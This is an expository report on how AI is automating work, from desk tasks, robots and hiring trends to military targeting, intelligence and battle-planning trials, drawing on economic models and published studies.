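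Speeding up decisions would now save far more time than speeding up drawing any further, although the decisions are no harder than before. Instant drawing would save only another 0.9 days, while halving the time for decisions would cut the project from 10.9 days to 5.9, a saving of 46%. Before AI, halving decision time would have saved just 5%.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds the same pattern in research spending. In his model, a 1% improvement in the machines raises the rate of progress by 1% times the machines' share of the research budget. When bottlenecks are strong, that share shrinks as the machines get better, so each further improvement speeds up progress by less. Automating more research tasks raises the share again.

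Workers who do the last remaining tasks can benefit for a while. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) describes a "focus" effect, in which workers freed from some tasks spend more time on the rest and do them better. Automation also makes the remaining tasks more valuable, so workers' income can rise. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by Joshua Gans, gives the example of a lawyer who stops reviewing routine documents and spends the time on strategy. The remaining tenth of the job can fill the lawyer's day if the better, cheaper service attracts enough clients; otherwise, the firm needs fewer lawyers. Gans also warns that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution is worth more but the firm can more easily replace the worker.

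High-value tasks attract investment. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve with data and finds that, when tasks are complements, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data and automation keeps spreading. If tasks were easy to substitute, capital could instead concentrate in tasks that already had plenty of data, and automation might stop at a small set of them. Strategy is among the tasks with the least data, so if tasks are complements, it should eventually attract investment. But spending more on a decision about a second front doesn't produce more cases to learn from, so progress in strategy could be slower than the model implies.

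People could also keep doing physical work after AI takes over strategy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people keep doing an essential physical task if computing power is capped below the amount needed to match their labour. No similar result shows that people will keep making strategic decisions merely because those decisions are important.

### Prediction and judgement

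One influential theory treats something close to strategy as the human part of a decision. It separates prediction from judgement, a distinction that Goldfarb and Lindsay later applied to war. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) defines judgement as working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible state of the world.

Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose AI puts the chance of fraud at 10%. If approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank $500 and refusing an honest customer costs $20, the bank should refuse any payment with more than about a 4% chance of fraud, including this one. If refusing an honest customer costs $200, perhaps because many such customers leave, the threshold rises to about 29% and the bank should approve this payment. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the right action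 depends on a judgement about costs.

Agrawal and colleagues find that better prediction makes judgement more valuable, as long as the judgement isn't too difficult. Their model assumes that only people can exercise judgement, which is the only reason they keep it as prediction improves, so the finding supports the three-stage order less than it seems to. In 2019, Agrawal and colleagues justified the assumption by saying that AI could not infer a person's preferences beyond simple experiments in closed environments. In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025), Agrawal still says that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs.

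The assumption is now doubtful as a claim about what AI can do. The reward models that developers use in training already predict which of two answers a person will prefer. A bank could similarly use records of customers who left after a refused payment to estimate what each refusal costs, which would turn its judgement about card payments into another prediction.

Leaving a market is different because the directors may have no settled preference for AI to learn. They might not know how many jobs in a port they would give up for higher profits until they have argued about it. They may also disagree, and data on what each director wants can't determine how much weight each should get. AI might still predict how the argument would end, or propose a compromise that everyone would accept. But someone would have to decide that the firm should act on that prediction, which requires authority more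 than skill. The theory therefore supports letting people keep the final say more than it supports the claim that AI will remain bad at strategy.

### Automation spreads along chains of steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a person or a machine does a task depends on the neighbouring tasks as well as the task itself. In one example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the results. If AI finds the data, analyses it and drafts the report, the data scientist can check just the draft instead of the result of each step. The paper calls a run of steps like this an AI chain.

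Suppose a data scientist takes 10 minutes to find the data and would need 12 minutes to check data that AI had found. If this were the only step, the data scientist should do it. But if AI already does the analysis and the draft, it may be better to let AI find the data too. Say AI gets the analysis and draft right 90% of the time and tries again after each failure. If each check of the draft takes 15 minutes, the data scientist spends an average of 16.7 minutes on checking. Letting AI find the data as well, with 95% reliability, lowers the success rate to 85.5% and raises the average to 17.5 minutes. This saves the data scientist 10 minutes of work and adds less than a minute of checking.

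Chains of tasks also make automation sudden. If each step in a ten-step chain succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chain succeeds about 90% of the time. A modest improvement in AI can therefore make a long chain worth automating, even if a similar improvement earlier changed almost nothing. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, even when the technology improves smoothly.

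To test their theory, Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of job tasks with records of how people use Anthropic's AI. They found that the steps AI does tend to be next to each other, and that AI does fewer steps in jobs where the steps suited to it are scattered. AI was also more likely to do a given kind of step in occupations where it did the neighbouring steps. These patterns fit the theory, although a language model supplied the order of steps in each occupation and may have made some workflows look tidier than they are.

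A chain of automated steps can span labour, research and strategy. AI that analyses data and writes reports might begin choosing the data, then the methods, and eventually the question, simply because handing each step back to a person is a nuisance. But the saving depends on the final check catching earlier mistakes. A reviewer who reads the finished report may notice a missing data file but not that the firm has spent a month studying the wrong market. Choosing the question is therefore probably one of the riskier steps to add to a chain, though a firm could easily add it without noticing.

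### When few tasks are left

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study what happens to wages as automation nears completion. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do the task. In their model, machines can do every task below a rising complexity threshold, and only people can do the rest. This order has little to do with a task's prestige. Walking over rough ground, for example, takes far more computing than adding up a spreadsheet. It's unclear where choosing a strategy would fall in this order.

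A small version of their model shows why the last human tasks don't always pay well. Suppose there are nine units of capital for each unit of labour, both are equally productive at the tasks they can do, and the elasticity is 0.5. Set both output and wages to 1 before any automation:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
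| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because the tasks that need people become the scarce ones. They later fall because the same number of workers crowds into fewer tasks. When 90% of tasks are automated, labour is no scarcer than capital, and a worker earns only what a unit of capital would earn, even though the other 10% still require people. More capital delays this fall. With 19 units of capital for each unit of labour, the wage at 90% automation would still be 3.6. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation.

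Displaced workers can't all move into strategic jobs. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill and in how easily machines can replace them, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers can earn ever more while most workers become worse off. Strategists could be that group if their work were automated last. Korinek and Suh also consider jobs that a society reserves for people, such as those of priests and judges, even after machines can do them. Enough such jobs could keep wages growing, but their survival would depend on law and custom rather than cost.

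New kinds of work might not protect people from automation for long. Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasise that innovation creates new tasks in which people have an advantage. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. For example, writing instructions for AI involves deciding what one wants, describing it, reading the result and judging whether to try again. Once machines can do each of these steps, they can do the new job too.

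Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects both views of automation to be right in turn. In the first phase, AI is better or cheaper than people in some narrow fields, and workers move to other tasks or fields. Cheaper services can increase demand, and work that still needs people becomes relatively better paid. The second phase begins when AI passes two thresholds. It must be autonomous enough to leave people nothing to do in the fields where it works, as when firms made up entirely of AI agents sell software without engineers to manage them. It must also be general enough that displaced workers have too few other fields to move to. People might still have a comparative advantage somewhere, but agents would keep getting cheaper, and wages can fall only so far.

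Leicht guesses, without modelling it, that the second phase will come about five years after the first. He expects AI to struggle with fuzzy tasks and the physical world, and political opposition to slow the spread of agent firms. A general AI that dealt with many weak links at once would shorten the gap. He also warns that employment could remain stable throughout the first phase, which would make predictions of mass displacement look wrong shortly before it happened.

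## How much civilian work has AI taken over, at desks and in the physical world?

AI now does a substantial part of many desk jobs, usually with a person directing or checking it. It does very little physical work outside places set up for robots. Fewer young people now work in the office and customer service jobs most exposed to AI, although economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused. At the shipping firm, the first stage of the three-stage order has begun for filling in customs forms but has hardly begun for moving containers.

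### What people use AI for at work

People use AI for far fewer tasks than it could do. An Anthropic study of the labour market found that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, while people already used Claude, the company's AI model, for 33%. According to IBTimes UK, about 30% of US workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, bartenders and dishwashers, were in jobs with no measurable use of Claude, because their tasks hardly appear in the usage data.

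Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports that sort samples of Claude conversations by task. In the June edition (Anthropic, 2026), the most common products of work conversations were documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%), email drafts (7%) and analyses or summaries (6%). These are shares of conversations, so a two-line email counts as much as a report that saved someone a week.

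Most of this isn't full automation. In the January edition, Anthropic found that people collaborated with Claude in just over half of chat app conversations, for example by revising a draft together or asking for feedback. Businesses that had connected Claude to their own software mostly used it to automate tasks. Anthropic (2026) found that the collaborative share had risen slightly by February in both the app and business use.

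How much a person is involved depends partly on the tool. A typical chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, where Claude works as an agent, a typical session that produces one has a single human prompt, though the requests are similar. Some of the apparent need for a person may therefore come from how chat apps work.

Managers use AI a lot, but seldom for management. They made up 23% of the roughly 9,700 Claude users in Anthropic's survey, while management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often named work that needs judgement and an understanding of context. These findings fit the expectation that AI will take over strategic judgement late, but the survey covered frequent users of one company's product, and people may underestimate how well AI can do the parts of their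 job they value most.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's task-length measure, or time horizon, tests what AI can do without help. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. They timed skilled people on the tasks, had AI agents attempt the same ones several times, and fitted a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

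chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where t is the time a skilled person needs and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time.

Suppose an AI has a horizon of 10 hours and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long, a gap of roughly the size that Kwa and colleagues found. Then k is about 0.86, and the curve gives these chances:

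| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 93% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

A 10-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can replace someone for 10 hours. A firm that needs 99% reliability and can't check the results quickly can hand over only tasks of about three minutes. Tasks of several hours may be worth handing over if the firm can check each result in a minute and try again.

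In early 2025 the best model's horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would have reached a full working day around the end of 2026. Redwood Research estimates a horizon of a month or more for public models on easily checked software tasks and about a twentieth of that on METR's tasks, which implies that the horizon on METR's tasks reached a full working day by March.

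The measure is less informative about ordinary office work. METR chose tasks that could be scored, mostly by a program, and none involves dealing with angry customers or moving physical goods. The people it timed lacked the background knowledge of someone who had held the job for years. An experienced clerk might finish in 10 minutes what takes an outsider two hours, and the task might also be hard for AI because it lacks the same background.

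### Rating tasks one by one

Researchers can cover many more kinds of work by asking AI models to rate job tasks. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) took 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job adverts and had eight models rate, from 0 to 1, how much of each task's substance current AI could do. A task that depends on physical presence or live, in-person judgement scores 0. The average role scored 0.36 after weighting to match the workforce.

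They then asked a model to redesign 10,000 of the more exposed roles without showing it the ratings. The tasks it assigned to AI had an average rating of 0.60, against 0.41 for those it left with people. It filled much of the time saved with routine reporting and monitoring, such as updating trackers and writing regular summaries, which scored 0.55. When told to add only work that AI couldn't already do well, it proposed more coaching, liaison and help for court users, and the average for the added work fell to 0.47. Routine paperwork therefore rates as moderately easier to automate than work that involves dealing with people.

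These ratings are models' opinions of what AI can do, and the study did not observe any automation. Fifteen specialists also rated a sample of the tasks, and their average closely matched the models', though individual specialists disagreed a good deal. The models disagreed most about junior clerical tasks. About half scored these tasks near zero and the rest scored them high, typically because they differed on whether a person had to be present.

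Seniority made little difference to the ratings. Average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.37 across grades, which run from administrative assistants to the senior officials who lead government strategy. Scores varied more across professions, from 0.31 to 0.48. If AI's abilities spread from routine work up to strategy, we would expect senior roles to score much lower than junior ones. The adverts may hide some of the difference, since they tend to leave out routine administration.

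Authority made more difference. In a separate exercise, the model had to remove one post from each of 80 teams. It never chose a senior post, although 54 teams had one, and its most common stated reason was that the junior or middle-ranking role lacked accountability or decision-making power. If real managers reasoned the same way, senior staff would keep their jobs because someone has to answer for the result, even if AI could do as much of their work as of a junior's.

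### Moravec's paradox

The Civil Service ratings mostly cover desk work. The best-known explanation of why machines lag at physical work comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

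Moravec's explanation was evolutionary, much like Lee's argument about engineering. Natural selection has been improving sight, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, so people use them too easily to notice how much computation they require. Abstract reasoning is very recent, and it may seem hard only because people are not very good at it.

Ten years later, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec suggested his own order. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that the growing power of computers slowly floods. Arithmetic and memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. His order has been a better guide so far than one that treats mental and manual labour as a single stage. It also fits the Civil Service ratings, in which direct contact with people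 seems harder to automate than reports.

Ege Erdil discussed what follows from this in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to how soon AI will do it. Stacking shelves is easy for almost everyone, yet it could be automated after much of accountancy. The evolutionary argument suggests that grasping will be harder to automate than algebra, but it gives no estimate of how much longer it will take.

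Physical skills are also slow to train. Language models began with an enormous stock of existing text, but nobody has recorded a comparable amount of data on what hands feel and do. Trial and error takes longer too. The small mathematics model described earlier worked through 61,440 graded answers in about three hours. A robot that needed 30 seconds for each attempt would take three weeks of non-stop work to make as many. Developers can use many robots at once or train in simulation, but a simulation has to reproduce friction, weight and soft materials well enough for the skill to work on a real robot.

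### What robots can do, and what they cost

What AI learns from text and images can help it control a robot, which we would not expect from the evolutionary argument alone. Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed this in *RT-2* (2023) by training a model on web text and images along with recordings of robots at work. The model could then follow instructions about objects that weren't in the robot recordings. The web data taught it new uses for the movements it already had, but no new movements.

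A robot also has to be very reliable to replace a person. One that packed 100 parts an hour and dropped 1 in 20 would need someone's help five times an hour.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) gives the broadest estimate of what robots can already do. It found that existing robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, which make up 34% of all working hours, but mostly in limited settings. In a Korean news report on the study, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, 최 (2026) explains that the settings ranged from assembly lines designed for robots, to fairly orderly places such as warehouses, to unpredictable ones such as roads.

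That three-quarters figure is weaker evidence against Moravec's paradox than it looks, because people have often automated a physical task by removing the part that needed human perception and dexterity, for example by making every box the same size and marking where it goes. Robots still struggle where people can't do that. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, but robots can do little of the work in nursing or general repair, even in tightly controlled conditions.

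Cost is the main obstacle to using robots for tasks they can already do. Economists expect a machine to take over a task only when it is cheaper than a person per unit of output. Anthropic estimates that robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks, including packing. Welding is more typical. A robot can make the weld, but 최 reports that automating the surrounding work, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, would cost about five times as much as using a person.

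If robot prices keep falling at about 3% a year, the competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. This forecast depends heavily on the price trend. With wages unchanged, the welder's fivefold gap would take about 53 years to close if prices fell 3% a year, 15 years at 10% and 7 years at 20%. Mass production of humanoid robots could plausibly lower prices faster than in the past, since most earlier industrial robots were built for narrower markets. But a one-off price cut of 20% would raise the competitive share only to about 0.8% of working hours.

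Robots' abilities have also improved slowly. Each year over the past half century, they became able to do about 2% of the physical work they still couldn't do. At that rate, it would take 34 years to halve the quarter of physical work that is still beyond them. AI could speed this up considerably, but companies would still have to build, deliver and maintain each robot, whereas a software company can offer a better language model to millions of offices on the day of its release.

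### Fewer hires, few layoffs

If AI were taking over much desk work, we would expect to see it in employment. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* compares US occupations by how much their exposure (how much of their work AI can do) rose as AI advanced from pre-chatbot machine learning to agents. Between early 2023 and the first half of 2026, total employment in the occupations whose exposure rose more did not fall relative to the others. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each extra 12 points of exposure on a 100-point scale. Twelve points is roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job.

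The decline was mainly in office and customer service work and among young people without degrees. Programmers and other technical workers accounted for little of it. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise, so employers seem to have hired fewer beginners and kept the staff they had. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

The UK Civil Service shows a similar pattern. Ledingham and colleagues found that in the second year after ChatGPT's release, it advertised about 10% fewer posts, relative to earlier hiring, in a typical group of jobs with AI exposure one standard deviation above average. The relationship was weak in the first year, as we'd expect if organisations need time to adopt a new technology.

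Employers give much the same account. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of these companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents against its approval rules. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's own technical hiring has shifted away from junior posts. However, an AI company's customers are likely to be ahead of other firms in using AI, and managers may find it easier to tell investors that AI is making them efficient than that business is slow.

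AI isn't the only possible cause of the decline in hiring. Companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, interest rates then rose sharply, and the technology sector began to shrink just as ChatGPT appeared. Remote work may also have contributed. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* reports that the decline among young workers shrinks by up to about half after controlling for how much remote work each occupation had and how that changed. Studies of official records in the Nordic countries have found little effect of AI on young workers.

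The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 showed no such decline, and the estimated decline is larger for periods ending in 2026 than for those ending in 2025. These facts make AI a likely contributor but don't establish how much of the decline it caused. AI could also take over a lot of work without reducing employment, if staff spend the time they save on something else or if cheaper services attract more customers.

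### The clerk before the docker

"Brute-force labour first" reasonably describes what has happened to routine mental work. Document checking, simple customer enquiries and standard reports take many hours and follow rules that someone can write down. Employers also seem to need fewer new people for this sort of work.

People don't use AI most for routine work, though. Computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude use, according to Anthropic, but only 4% of US jobs. Programming is skilled and well paid, and much of it is far from routine. The workers most exposed to AI, measured by observed use, are also more likely to have graduate qualifications. IBTimes UK reports that 17.4% of them do, compared with 4.5% of workers with no exposure.

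The occupations where people use AI most are therefore not the ones that have lost the most young workers. This may be because companies want more software when it gets cheaper, but have a limited number of forms to check. If so, clerks would lose work to AI sooner than programmers even if AI were equally good at both jobs.

For most manual work, the description is wrong so far. The heaviest and most repetitive physical jobs are often the ones where wages are lowest, particularly in poor countries. *Global Automation Atlas*, which used a language model to judge what firms in 124 economies could profitably automate, found that physical work made up about 25% of the automatable tasks in rich countries and about 5% in poor ones. A port with high wages and identical containers may well automate its cranes soon, but a port where wages are low and cargo arrives in sacks could automate its customs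 forms decades before its loading.

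## How much military work has AI taken over?

In the armed forces that use AI most, software now does much of the work of finding targets and sorting intelligence. Robots carry supplies over the most dangerous ground, though people still steer most of them remotely. Planning tools have beaten human staffs in trials, but only at one step of planning, and people still decide what a war is for. Armies have brought machines into targeting and front-line supply because of the speed and danger involved, while much of the Pentagon's duller paperwork is still done as it was decades ago.

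### Carrying, driving and flying

Ukraine's ministry of defence counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026, 14,059 in May, 25,136 in August and 31,769 in November, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The number doubled about every five months. The robots take ammunition, food and water to the front and bring wounded soldiers back. The figures come from a government at war, but each mission leaves a record in the army's battle management system, and specialists check the results.

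It is less clear what share of all supply work this represents. In EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026), the 80% figure comes from a battalion commander and covers a single army corps. Farr's *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (2026) reports that supply and evacuation make up about 95% of robot tasks in the units with the most robots.

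Humans still do most of the driving. A soldier who once drove a truck to the front can now steer a robot from a shelter, so the robot is exposed to the danger while the soldier still drives. AI is starting to take over the driving. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that drove itself almost 20 kilometres along a route its crew had scanned beforehand, which left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. Scanning the route makes the task easier, as marking the floor does in a warehouse. It probably helps less on a road that shellfire keeps changing.

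Danger also strengthens the economic case for robots. Anthropic estimates that robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks, but that estimate compares them with civilian workers. Suppose a military robot costs $10,000 and survives ten trips, so that each delivery costs $1,000. If a driver on the same road would have a 1-in-200 chance of dying on each trip, the army pays $200,000 for each life it saves, which most armies would consider cheap. An army at peace has much less reason to buy robots. Ukraine ordered over 22,000 ground robots between January and July 2026, whereas the Pentagon committed a little over $115 million to ground-robot programmes for the year, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*.

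Robots have had less success as fighters. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the attack. Russia also uses supply robots, and Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 of Russia's ground robots in 2026, forcing Russia to send troops and armour on supply runs instead. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also reports the Ukrainian General Staff's lower tally of 3,213 since 2022. The two counts may define a hit differently, but the gap is a reason not to rely heavily on either.

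A pilot normally steers a small aerial attack drone by watching live video from its camera. A jammer can cut that link, so some drones in Ukraine use AI to find the target themselves, as Jon Lindsay explains in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Lindsay also notes that air defence systems such as the American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome have long had fully automatic modes. Armies were therefore willing to let machines fire on their own well before any machine could carry supplies over rough ground by itself.

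### Finding and tracking targets

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes the software behind this. The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combined intelligence from hundreds of sources to identify and rank targets. Anthropic's Claude worked inside Maven as an extra layer of reasoning, and a third system, Lattice, merged sensor data. Lindsay classes Claude and Maven as decision support because they help planners sort information and set priorities, but people make the final decisions. Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in Gaza, are in the same category.

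People could check a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, because many can work at once. If each target took one officer half an hour, the work would take 500 hours, or 42 officers each working a 12-hour shift. A large headquarters could find 42 officers, and it could do much of the checking before the war began. Officers have much less time to check new targets that appear during the fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind a strike.

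Information checked in advance can go out of date. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to media reports cited by O'Connor, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings, so nobody outside it can say how much AI contributed. Overwhelmed people also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

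There is little sign so far that AI targeting spares civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked at early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found more civilian harm after its introduction and no evidence that it had reduced harm. The increase doesn't show that AI was the cause, since the pace of a campaign can change for many other reasons.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the decision afterwards, rather than whether a person or a machine makes it. A strike could in principle provide the quick feedback that makes it easier to train AI on a task, because someone can find out within days what the building was. If nobody looks, neither the software nor the staff can learn from the mistake.

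### Sorting intelligence

AI may have changed intelligence work more than it has changed weapons, though the change in intelligence work attracts less attention. The Washington Institute reports that Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force special operations, credited AI with cutting the time it took to get intelligence to aircraft crews over Iran from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers about 330 kilometres in 25 minutes, so a crew could previously have flown past an air-defence battery long before a warning about it arrived.

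In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) argue that military intelligence will be among the first areas in which advanced AI gives one country an advantage over another. They imagine a country of "CIA analysts in a data-center" that combines satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents into one system that officials can query. They think this ability has received much less discussion than autonomous weapons and machine strategists. They also ran an uplift study, which tests how much AI improves performance at a task, but they describe the study as preliminary, and it predates the much stronger models of 2026.

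There are good reasons to expect AI to take over intelligence analysis early. The raw material is already digital, and there is far more of it than analysts can read. An analyst's report also doesn't commit anyone to act, so an agency can use AI for it without giving up authority. Kruus and colleagues concentrate on questions that have a factual answer, such as where a unit was last week. AI can train on such questions because someone can eventually check the answers. It's much harder to check an estimate of what a rival leader would do if an ally withdrew, particularly if the ally never withdraws.

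This kind of intelligence is used for strategy, but producing it is mostly execution work under the definitions used here. An official decides what to ask, and the system searches for the answer. Similarly, a brigade that had AI watch its drone video would still decide what to watch for.

NATO has adopted its own version of Maven, which reached what NATO (2026) calls "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. This means that the software met the headquarters' requirements, but it isn't a measure of how much of the staff's work the software now does. The system can run models from different companies, including France's Mistral AI and the US company Meta, and NATO has cleared it for use on classified networks. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that more than 50 applications went into service on it during 2025. Some 550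 people have used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

### Drafting plans

Samuel Canter, a former staff officer at the Pentagon and the White House, writes in *Automating the Action Officer* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that the Pentagon's action officers, who handle its daily business, do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1996 or 1956. They still make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate between offices, even though paperwork takes up much of military staffs' time and looks easy to automate.

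Canter divides this work into five stages. A task arrives, someone assigns it, an officer analyses the problem, the officer produces a paper or briefing, and someone follows up until the job is done. Suitable software already exists, and Canter is confident that agencies could automate much of the work, but they lack a shared idea of where to use it. If one office starts answering requests in minutes while the next still takes a week, their work is no longer synchronised. If agencies automate too much, officers may lose the habit of critical thinking, and nobody may be clearly accountable for the result.

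The US Air Force has gone further in trials of battle planning. Its DASH experiments compare people with and without AI tools on small parts of the job. Seven teams of developers, six from companies and one from the military, took part in DASH 2 and DASH 3. In DASH 2, the developers watched crews work unaided and had two weeks to build their tools. A later experiment, MASH, joined three tools from different companies into one chain.

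| Trial | Task | People alone | With AI | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially level with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% valid | Under a minute | 97% valid for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match weapons and draft courses of action | 1 assignment in 50 to 60 minutes | 5 or 6 in the same time, by one captain's account | Analysis still under way |

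The two accounts of DASH 2 differ on accuracy. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software as "on par" with people and reports that a single adjustment would have raised one tool from 70% valid recommendations to more than 90%. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports a more cautious assessment from a general on the project, who told reporters that not all the plans would have worked and that the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

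Subtle mistakes reduce the time AI saves, because someone has to look for them. The software in DASH 2 produced plans about 400 times faster than people did. If an officer then needs two minutes to check each plan, checking ten plans takes 20 minutes, and the advantage per plan falls from 400-fold to less than threefold. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports a fivefold or sixfold gain from MASH. That is probably a better guide to what a staff would notice, although it is one captain's impression and not a measured average.

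The most impressive result is the 97% in DASH 3, which Henley (2026) presents beside the 48% for people in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The comparison favours the machines in several ways, starting with its use of the best tool against people in general. The participants were mostly air specialists, and the problems were deliberately outside their training and set under time pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the developers of the winning tool had reorganised the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form it could use, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Henley also reports that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff added effects such as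 closed airfields by hand. The trial was therefore a weak test of the kind of mistake that worried the general in DASH 2.

Even so, people in a real crisis are often tired, rushed and facing something unfamiliar, so software that doesn't miss details in a long document has an advantage. The larger limitation is that the trial covered only the drafting of courses of action, which is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an executable plan. If every step took equally long, doing this one instantly would shorten the process by about 8%. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

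The Air Force now wants to try harder problems. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, as saying that it would present staff with ambiguous situations in which "there is no perfect answer". These problems would be closer to strategy and much harder to score. An assessor can check whether a plan has enough fuel, but it's less clear what 97% would mean if experienced officers disagreed about what the plan should achieve.

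### Command and the value of judgement

No army is known to have let AI choose its war aims. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) influentially argues that better AI makes the people who choose those aims more important. It starts from the economics of complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Similarly, AI makes predictions easier to produce, so armies will make more of them, and each one needs someone to judge what matters and what to do about it.

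The argument has an exception when commanders can say in advance exactly what to do in each situation, because a machine can then apply that one judgement thousands of times. This exception explains much of what armies have automated. An order to shoot down any missile heading for a city is easy to write, and radar supplies good data on where a missile is going, which is presumably why air defence had automatic modes so early. But nobody can write an equally simple rule for whether a commander's house is worth attacking when there is a clinic next door. If AI finds 1,000 such houses, an army has 1,000 of these judgements to make. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect many of them to be made by junior officers, who will need a better grasp of politics than they do now.

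They sort military tasks by how much data is available and how hard it is to agree on the aim:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear aim** | Machines do well: logistics and administration | Machines are risky: errors in targeting |
| **Disputed aim** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People do better: strategy and command |

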